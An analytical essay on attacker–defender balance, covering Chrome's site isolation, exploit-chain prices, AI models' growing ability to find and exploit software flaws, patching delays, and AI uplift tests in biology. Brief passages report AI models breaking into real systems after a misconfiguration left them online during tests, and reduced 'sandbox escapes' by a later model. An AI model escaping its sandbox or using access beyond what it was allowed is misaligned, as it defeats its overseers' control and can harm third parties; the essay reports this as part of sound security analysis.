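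Suppose an attacker lures someone to a malicious page and takes full control of its renderer. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that the attacker still can't get the passwords Chrome has saved for other sites, the data those sites have stored, or their permission to use the microphone. The browser process keeps its own record of which site each renderer belongs to, so the attacker can't get these by making the renderer claim to belong to another site. The attacker can read everything on the malicious site's own pages, as well as images, video and scripts from other sites, which any page may embed.

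Reis and colleagues counted 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages. Site Isolation blocks flaws of this kind by design, and reports of them fell from nine in the six months before its launch to two in the six months after. The numbers are small, and some researchers had probably moved on to flaws in Site Isolation itself or to the images it doesn't protect. Site Isolation increased memory use by 9 to 13% and delayed the first appearance of a page by about 2% at most.

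Google (2022) says that before 2015, attackers needed only one bug to steal a user's secrets from other websites, but that with Site Isolation, one bug is almost never enough to do serious harm, and attackers often need two or more. This makes statistics on attacks harder to interpret. If every successful attack now uses two bugs instead of one, the number of bugs that defenders catch attackers using can double without any more people being attacked.

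### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker has to cross three independent layers and has the same chance of crossing each.

| Chance of crossing each layer | Chance of crossing all three | Full attempts needed for at least an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 693 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 1 |

If better attackers raise their chance of crossing each of three independent layers from 0.1 to 0.9, they become nine times as likely to cross any one layer and 729 times as likely to cross all three.

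The table assumes that an attacker who fails at any layer has to start again. That may be true of a live attack, but someone with a copy of the software can work on one layer at a time and keep whatever succeeds. If each attempt on a layer has a 0.1 chance of success, each layer then takes ten attempts on average, so all three take 30 instead of 1,000. A fourth layer adds only ten more. Lengthening a cryptographic key helps far more, because nobody can test its bits one at a time.

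Attempts against a real target carry more risk, since a failed exploit often crashes something and may alert the defender. Google (2024) points out that Chrome's design can help attackers here, because it runs pages in separate processes. A crash may leave the rest of the browser running, so an attacker who accepts the risk of detection can try again.

Layers also fail together if they share a flaw. Site Isolation and Chrome's sandbox both rely on the operating system to keep processes apart, so one kernel flaw could defeat both. In the example, if there is a 1% chance that an attacker has a flaw that opens all three layers, the attacker's total chance of success rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 1.01%. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* lists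 beside least privilege, is to minimize such shared parts.

Differences in attackers' skill have a similar effect. If half of all attackers have a 0.1 chance of crossing each of three layers and the other half have a 0.9 chance, 36.5% of attacks succeed, compared with the 12.5% found by multiplying the average chance of 0.5 for each layer. The rate is higher because the attackers who get through one layer are mostly the ones who can get through the others.

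### Tedious barriers and flawless ones

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defenses that make an attack tedious rather than impossible, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and in many copies at once. If attackers have a 90% chance of crossing each tedious layer, a defender needs 66 independent layers to reduce their chance of crossing them all to 0.1%. A layer with no flaw stops every attempt to cross it, however skilled the attacker. Even if there were a 1% chance that such a layer did have a flaw, putting it behind two tedious layers would limit the chance of crossing all three to 0.81%.

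Many real barriers are between these extremes. Carlini and colleagues count address randomization, which hides where the kernel keeps things in memory, as a hard barrier, although their model got past it several times. It is hard in the sense that an attacker usually needs another flaw, not just patience, to get past it, so its value depends on how many flaws are left to find.

Google (2024) defends barriers that only make attacks harder and warns against "security nihilism", which means rejecting any defense that a determined attacker could get around. Chrome has many users and many kinds of attackers. Some attackers know only one part of the browser, and others depend on a purchased tool that fails if a single technique stops working. Making an attack harder therefore protects some users, even if it doesn't stop the best-funded spies. This argument is persuasive as long as most attackers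 have limited skill, but it is weaker if they can get the missing skill from an AI model. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working exploit by morning.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one such barrier holds. V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, has its own small sandbox inside the renderer. AI models had to write working exploits for 41 known V8 flaws, all since repaired. Mythos Preview escaped the inner sandbox in more than half of cases, and no other model did so reliably. An attacker who gets that far controls one tab and still has to escape the renderer.

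Mythos Preview has crossed the outer layers too, in one case by combining four vulnerabilities into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defenses. It did better when it started with an ordinary account on the machine, building nearly a dozen working attacks that each combined two to four flaws. These results cover one model as of April 2026, so they don't show how long the remaining layers will last.

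### What a full chain costs

A set of exploits that crosses every layer is called a *chain*, and buyers publish what they will pay for one. Google and Apple offer rewards so they can repair the flaws. Brokers such as Crowdfense buy secret exploits and resell them to government agencies. The Crowdfense prices below come from Paganini's *Crowdfense is offering a larger 30M USD exploit acquisition program* (2024) and TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. The reward amounts come from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* and from Apple.

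| What the buyer gets | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a Chrome renderer, still inside the sandbox | Crowdfense | $200,000 |
| Escape from Chrome's sandbox alone | Crowdfense | $200,000 |
| Full Chrome chain on a desktop computer | Crowdfense | $1.5 million |
| Escape from a leading brand of virtual machine | Crowdfense | $500,000 |
| Full Chrome chain | Google | up to $250,000 |
| Control of Apple's browser engine plus a sandbox escape | Apple | up to $300,000 |
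| Spyware-grade iPhone chain that needs no click | Apple | up to $2 million, before bonuses |

Crowdfense also offers $100,000 for a flaw that gives an ordinary Windows program full privileges. The three parts of a desktop Chrome chain would therefore cost about $500,000 if bought separately, a third of the price of a complete chain. Some of the difference probably pays for making the parts work together reliably, since Google notes that many bugs combine badly with the next step.

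Exploit prices have risen as browsers have added layers. Chromium Blog (2012) announced a $60,000 reward for a full Chrome exploit, about a quarter of today's maximum. In 2025 Google paid $250,000 for a single sandbox escape, according to Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*. But after a surge of AI-assisted reports in 2026, Google cut its base reward for a single memory flaw in Chrome to $500, with more for flaws that are easier to exploit. It kept the maximum for a full chain, which can earn 500 times as much as a basic bug.

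The cost of building a chain may be falling much faster than these prices indicate. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used a publicly available model to build a three-bug chain in six days. The chain let a web page run code on Windows, and Google has since fixed all three bugs.

An attacker also only has to develop a chain once. iVerify, a phone security company, describes two iPhone chains, Coruna and DarkSword, that governments and criminal groups used in mass attacks in 2026. Both then leaked, so people who could never have built them got them for free.

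Chaining flaws together has a lasting disadvantage for attackers because fixing any one flaw can break the whole chain. If defenders have an independent 10% chance of fixing each flaw in a given month, an attack that needs one flaw has a 90% chance of still working a month later, while an attack that needs three has only a 73% chance. If AI helps defenders fix flaws faster, long chains will stop working soonest.

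### Spectre and the limits of the model

In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, an attack that could read memory in a browser's renderer without using any bug in the browser. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work still affects how long later operations take. A malicious page could measure those times and work out data that the browser should have kept from it.

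The designers of these rules assumed that a processor either runs an instruction or doesn't. They didn't account for work that the processor starts and then abandons, so code that followed the rules perfectly could still leak data.

Browser makers first made their clocks less precise, but attackers can build other clocks or amplify timing differences. Browser makers also changed how browsers translate JavaScript, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and did not stop some versions of the attack. Reis and colleagues assumed that a page can read everything in its own process, so they chose to keep other sites' secrets out of it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also concluded that only separate processes would protect memory from such attacks, according to The Hacker News (2021).

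Google started work on Site Isolation before anyone knew about Spectre, to defend against ordinary bugs in the renderer. It also helped against Spectre because it limited what an attacker could reach, however they got in. It doesn't stop related attacks that leak data from other processes or from the kernel. Those require fixes to the hardware and the operating system.

Isolation can also fail because someone sets it up wrongly. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had left Claude models connected to the internet during security tests and that the models had broken into real systems.

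### Keeping the isolating part small

A layer is most likely to be free of flaws if it is small, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder called economy of mechanism. In a browser, the equivalent of Buterin's secure core is the part that isolates the other components from each other. RockSalt, the verified checker in Fisher and colleagues' table, is a small layer of this kind. It examines untrusted machine code before a browser runs it and rejects any code that might leave its permitted area. The program that produced the code can be large and unreliable, because the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

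Browser makers are moving in this direction, mostly without full proofs. Apple has blocked thousands of connections from its page-rendering process to other parts of the system, any of which an attacker might have used. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026) describes a prototype of a small "browser kernel" and experiments with using Rust to rewrite the code that decides which site's data each renderer may have. The V8 team has built a checker for the intermediate code that V8 runs. Code that passes should be unable to corrupt memory outside V8's inner sandbox, but the team plans to use the checker only where it doesn't slow the browser too much.

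Rust alone won't make the code that enforces the sandbox flawless. In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Chrome engineer Gough describes two logic bugs that let attackers escape the sandbox on Windows, and expects such bugs to remain even after all memory errors are gone. To rule them out, designers would have to specify which requests the browser process should grant to each renderer and prove that it grants no others.

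## AI bug finding and the race to patch

Most software has no proof of correctness, and much of it is written in unsafe languages, so its owners depend on finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. They can't gain an advantage as they would in cryptography, by choosing a longer key, because both sides can run similar AI models on the same code. Defenders also have to repair each flaw and install the repair on every machine, which attackers don't.

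### What AI can find and exploit

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested finding and repairing software flaws together. In the 2025 final, AI systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. They found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, about four fifths of those they found. This result was encouraging because, in the zero-day model, more searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. But the competitors didn't have to persuade anyone to accept or install a patch.

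AI has since become much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave two models flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The exploits took over the engine when it ran without the rest of the browser's defenses.

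Cheng and colleagues report a similar jump on 898 known flaws in the V8 engine, the Linux kernel and other programs. With standard protections off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. With protections on, Mythos Preview took full control of the process for 21 of the separate set of 41 V8 flaws. Since developers had already fixed all these flaws, the results matter most for people who are slow to install patches.

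Searching for unknown flaws has also become cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, starting each run from a different file. The search cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known which run would succeed. An attacker could afford the whole search too, since $20,000 is a tenth of what Crowdfense offers for control of a Chrome renderer.

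*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could do tasks at that level before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company that would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

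It is less clear how much better the newest models are at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. For discovery, it had to rely on counts of reported flaws. At 21 major organizations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

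Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage for defenders may be that it raises fewer false alarms. A model that can build an exploit can check that a flaw is real before a person reviews it.

Later models have kept improving. On a test of complete attack scenarios, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports a further gain in November in finding flaws.

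### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

None of these tests pitted an attacker against a defender. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes the 23 contests that did, in which the defenders' lead depended on the scoring. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. This gave 46 attackers and 46 defenders in total.

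| Result | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender fixed a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The biggest drop came from the requirement to keep the service running. In 14 of the 25 cases where a defender fixed a flaw, the service failed some of its availability checks, sometimes because of an unrelated change. Companies also need to keep their services running, so they test patches before installing them, which takes time.

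The last row understates how well the defenders did, because it counts a defender who kept the attacker out without fixing anything as a failure. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines. The defenders had the advantage of starting with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only a network address. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that predates the jump in exploit writing, so current models might produce a different result.

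### Are defenders running out of flaws to find?

If defenders were approaching saturation, repeated searches of the same code would find fewer and fewer flaws. The best evidence of this comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview searched it in spring 2026. According to Epoch AI, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

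Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. The project had assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as minor vulnerabilities. Curl may therefore have few serious vulnerabilities left that current models can find.

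A defender who has found every flaw one model can find may have to start again when the next model appears. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws after searching Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as after searching Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. Mozilla did not think the new flaws belonged to new classes. It rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite human researchers, which suggests that people could have found the same flaws with enough time.

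Claude has been finding some flaws more than once, which looks like another sign of saturation. Anthropic publishes a coded entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, found that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, out of 7,349. VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

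Ecologists use repeats of this kind to estimate how many fish are in a pond. If they mark and release 100 fish, later catch 100 and find marks on 20, the pond probably holds about 500. The method fails if some fish are much easier to catch than others, and some bugs are much easier for a model to find than others. The overlap between runs in the tests by Paina and colleagues would suggest that each run had found more than half of all the bugs, but even the most expensive searches found less than a fifth of those that human maintainers had fixed. A model that keeps finding the same bugs may therefore be near its own limit while most of the bugs remain.

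Elsewhere the totals are still rising. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in late 2025, more than 1,400 in October 2026 and 1,093 in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft credits AI for the increase. Anthropic's list of possible flaws in open-source software grew by about 3,100 between late May and early September and by another 11,800 in the next eight weeks. Part of this growth comes from newer models and a wider search, so it doesn't show whether any particular program is running out of flaws.

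Nobody has good figures for how fast new code adds flaws. Suppose a team writes 50,000 lines of C a year, with the density of memory flaws that Google has seen in Android's older languages. The team would add about 50 flaws a year, so if it found and fixed 40, the number remaining would grow by ten. At the density Google has found in Rust, the team would add about one memory flaw every hundred years. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) described AI-written code as generally full of vulnerabilities, though improving. If that is still true, AI is adding flaws to some programs while removing them from others.

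Most defenders, apart from a few projects like curl, are probably still far from saturation. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by both sides can help the attacker at that stage.

### From discovery to a patch

When AI finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write, test and release a patch, and users have to install it before it makes them safer.

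In April 2026, over 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far the open-source flaws had got by November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
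| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 98% of the possible flaws were therefore still unpatched, hardly better than in April. Maintainers had patched a larger share of the flaws they had been told about. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, in May. By November they had patched 12%.

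The percentage is low partly because the number of reports has grown rapidly, and flaws reported in October have had little time to be fixed. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched more than five months later. That maximum may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. From May to November, maintainers received about 640 reports a month and patched about 97. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 flaws still waiting would take nearly four years, even with no new reports.

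VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes because it uses the public entries in Anthropic's records, while Anthropic counts every patch it knows about. Both totals may be too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

The first delay is human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had more than 29,000 possible flaws in October but had reviewed only about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. Anthropic already sends many reports without outside review, including 3,225 of the 5,087 in the table.

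This moves much of the work to maintainers, many of them volunteers. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Stenberg received unreviewed reports on a much harder target and rejected three quarters of those he had assessed.

Writing the patch is the next delay. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

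Organizations that fix their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single release. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to their not having to go through outside volunteers. AI can evidently help people write patches quickly when they have the time and authority to act on the findings.

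### From a patch to an installed fix

A released patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can learn from it that a flaw exists. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws published over the previous two years.

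Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities faster than organizations patch them. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the security company Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026 for the figure in its title. If organizations patch at a steady rate and the median time to patch is 87 days, only about 5% have installed the fix after a week. For 90% to have installed it by then, the median would have to be about two days.

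*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026), an analysis of older attacks, suggests that defenders have more time to patch. It covers 1,656 flaws that the US agency CISA lists as exploited. The median flaw was listed 272 days after it was published, and only 23% were listed within a week. By this measure, an organization that installed every patch within a month would have been in time for about 70% of the flaws, whereas by Rapid7's measure it would have been too late for at least 71%.

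The figures differ partly because the sources count different things. CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack, and it started the list only in 2021, when it added many older flaws at once. Rapid7's figure covers one recent quarter, so it is probably the better guide to how soon attacks now begin. Heaton's data show that attackers keep using old flaws for years.

So far, the rise in discovered vulnerabilities has not produced a matching rise in attacks. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws by November 30, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. Microsoft had marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them.

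These numbers suggest that most of what AI finds is of little use to attackers, or that defenders are fixing it first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that real attacks are concentrated in a small share of flaws. But Microsoft's marks mainly record what it knew when it published each flaw, so they miss later attacks on people who hadn't installed the patch, as well as attacks that nobody noticed. AI may help uncover those unnoticed attacks. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that a researcher using Claude discovered the one Microsoft flaw in November's release that attackers were already exploiting.

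### Old software and few staff

The defenders who patch most slowly are most at risk if attacks become easier. A small clinic or water company may have one person to look after all its computers, some of which control equipment that can't stop for an update. It also has a reason to delay patching, because a bad patch could break that equipment immediately, while the attack it is meant to prevent may never come.

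Moody's expects small and medium-sized companies to become more profitable targets as AI reduces the cost of an attack. If a break-in takes $10,000 of skilled work and brings in $3,000 on average, criminals have no reason to attempt it. If AI can do the same work for $100 of computing, the attack becomes profitable, even if the target has no more flaws than before.

Better AI for finding flaws does little to help these organizations directly, because they didn't write the software and often can't change it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to its strongest model and a $35 million fund to secure open-source software. Those measures help a clinic only if its supplier uses them and releases a patch that is easy to install. Schneier points out that many internet-connected devices have no team to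 update them, and some can't accept updates.

The remaining options are mostly old ones that don't depend on any single patch. An organization can require a second proof of identity at login, keep detailed logs, and cut vulnerable machines off from the internet. Schneier also suggests AI systems that inspect incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach software nobody can fix. A small organization could buy this protection as a service instead of hiring experts. But attackers may learn to get past the filter, and they could then exploit the flaw because it is still unfixed.

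Large organizations aren't necessarily safer. Moody's notes that a big network has more points to attack, and a company with 50,000 computers can install a patch on 99% of them and still leave 500 exposed.

### Who gains, and when

Carlini and colleagues think attackers might gain in the short run and defenders in the long run. They compare AI models with fuzzers, which people feared would help attackers. Fuzzers did at first, but developers now rely on them to find flaws. Mozilla also expects defenders to end up with the advantage.

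Fuzzers are an imperfect comparison because they find crashes but don't write exploits. An attacker with a fuzzer still needed rare skills to turn a crash into an exploit, and AI can now supply those skills. AI can also write patches, which fuzzers can't. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI speeds up writing and installing patches as much as it has sped up attacks. Judging by the evidence from 2026, exploit writing has improved faster than most organizations' ability to install patches.

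Carlini and colleagues' argument is stronger for flaws that developers could catch before releasing a program. No outsider has to report those flaws, and users never have to install a fix. An attacker can search only what has been released, so a developer who searches first with an equally good model has an advantage that doesn't depend on quick patching, though it is smaller than the advantage a proof gives.

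For similar reasons, Schneier expects defenders to do well with new software and attackers to concentrate on old software. He is less confident that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching requires a broader understanding of the program. Defenders who use the same software can pool resources to search it for flaws, but attackers can also reuse one exploit against many targets. Even with the verified core that Buterin expects, most existing programs would need patches for years.

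AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their strongest models. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Moody's cites an estimate from the AI Security Institute that openly downloadable models are 4 to 7 months behind the best ones in hacking skill, compared with 6 to 10 months previously.

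A six-month head start is barely enough. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day, take a month to confirm and report it, and need two weeks to patch it. If users then take a median of 107 days to install the patch, about 40% of machines will still lack it when attackers catch up. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported have no patch yet.

Moody's says nobody has publicly documented a large autonomous campaign by real attackers. It thinks the main obstacles, high computing costs and limited access to the best models, are probably temporary. VulnCheck thinks the danger has been exaggerated, and the small number of exploited flaws supports that view for now. Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so both have a commercial interest in how serious people believe the danger is.

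Lohn's paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) finds no single answer to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more across cybersecurity. Later results support this view. A browser maker that can fix hundreds of flaws in one release and update its users automatically may already be benefiting from AI, while a factory that runs an unsupported control system becomes easier to attack and gets no patches.

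## Biology: what defenders have and what they lack

Once developers finish a software patch, they can copy it to every machine for almost nothing. Defenders against a new disease, however, have to make vaccine for each person and persuade that person to take it, while the virus or other pathogen copies itself. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a short essay from a group that campaigns against building more advanced AI, relies on this difference to conclude that attackers seem to have the advantage in biology. But defenders have tools besides vaccines, and attackers have slow physical work to do too.

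### From the first patients to a vaccine

COVID-19 shows how long each stage of a response can take. The earliest confirmed patients fell ill in the first half of December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on December 31. Scientists soon identified a new coronavirus, and on January 11, 2020, a team published its genome, the full genetic sequence that others needed to design tests and vaccines. The table shows the timeline of Moderna's vaccine from that day.

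| Stage | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Genome published to vaccine designed | 2 | Computation and expert judgment |
| Design to first volunteer | 63 | Making a first batch, laboratory tests, permission for a trial |
| First volunteer to start of the large trial | 133 | Checking doses, safety and immune responses in people |
| Start of the large trial to first result | 112 | Vaccinating volunteers and waiting for some to fall ill |
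| First result to US authorization | 32 | Safety data and official review |
| Total | 342 | |

Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was slightly faster. Britain authorized it on December 2, 326 days after the genome appeared.

Only the first stage was mainly computation. If AI had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, the total would have fallen from 342 days to 340. The design was quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which part of the virus to show the immune system. For a less familiar pathogen, working that out could take months or years, and AI might save much more time.

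The large trial was slow because some volunteers have to catch a disease before anyone can tell whether a vaccine prevents it. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. Everyone received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose, so no illness could count until 42 days after a volunteer's first dose. The first analysis covered 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. If the virus had been half as common, collecting that many cases after the first 42 days would have taken about twice as long. AI could help choose trial sites where infections are about to rise, but researchers would still have to wait for volunteers to get sick.

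Making and delivering the vaccines took even longer. Companies started making doses before they knew whether their vaccines worked, yet Pfizer had to cut its target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million. The world reached a billion doses in late April 2021. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Tests came much sooner. WHO published instructions for a test two days after the genome appeared, although faulty kits then held back testing in the United States for weeks. In June 2020, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already had, saved the lives of some severely ill patients. Paxlovid, a pill that Pfizer developed for the virus, didn't receive US authorization until December 2021, nearly two years after the genome appeared.

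The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to provide access to tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Vaccine design can already take only days, so success depends mostly on what defenders do before an outbreak. They can develop and test vaccines against whole families of viruses, keep factories and trial sites ready, and agree with regulators on what evidence will be enough. In a trial like Moderna's, 42 of the 100 days would pass before researchers counted any cases, so regulators would probably have to rely at first on volunteers' immune responses.

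In January 2026, the Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* warned that readiness was becoming more fragile. Outbreaks of mpox, Ebola, measles and other diseases in 2025 had exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access to treatment. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports that the Secretariat considers the 100-day goal impossible in many regions.

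Even a vaccine that met the goal could not contain a fast epidemic on its own. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when scientists identify a pathogen, and infections double every five days. In 100 days, infections would double 20 times, reaching about a billion. Real epidemics slow down before that because people become immune or avoid one another, but defenders still need something that works in the first weeks.

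### How much AI has helped attackers

Attackers also depend on laboratory work, which beginners find hard. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models, with the safety filters off, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so access to AI made no significant difference.

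This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further on average, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

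Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' conversations and notebooks that the models had often given wrong advice, even about a step done entirely on a computer. This was another cause of the trial's result, which many people had taken to mean that a chatbot can't teach laboratory skill. In one task, only 29 of the 60 people who requested materials ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

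People with existing expertise may be a greater concern than beginners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved debate about whether AI mostly enables beginners or makes experts more efficient. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. It also notes that equipment, controlled materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles, and does not estimate how much AI has raised the overall risk.

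AI developers make their own assessments before releasing a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between the two, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Fable 5.1, "with some uncertainty."

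In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November results for Mythos 5.2. In one biological exercise, participants had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without AI; their estimate for reports produced with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but he doubts that tests like these would reveal a sudden leap in advance.

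OpenAI similarly rates its newest models "High" for biological and chemical capability, a level at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI also invited two pandemic experts to look for dangerous new ideas using GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that they found the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats. SecureBio, an outside tester, found the model highly capable but found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

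None of these tests comes close to a real attack, and laws and treaties limit how close researchers can go. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the tests are from estimating actual danger. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's judgment depended heavily on exercises with human participants, and asks for outside evaluations.

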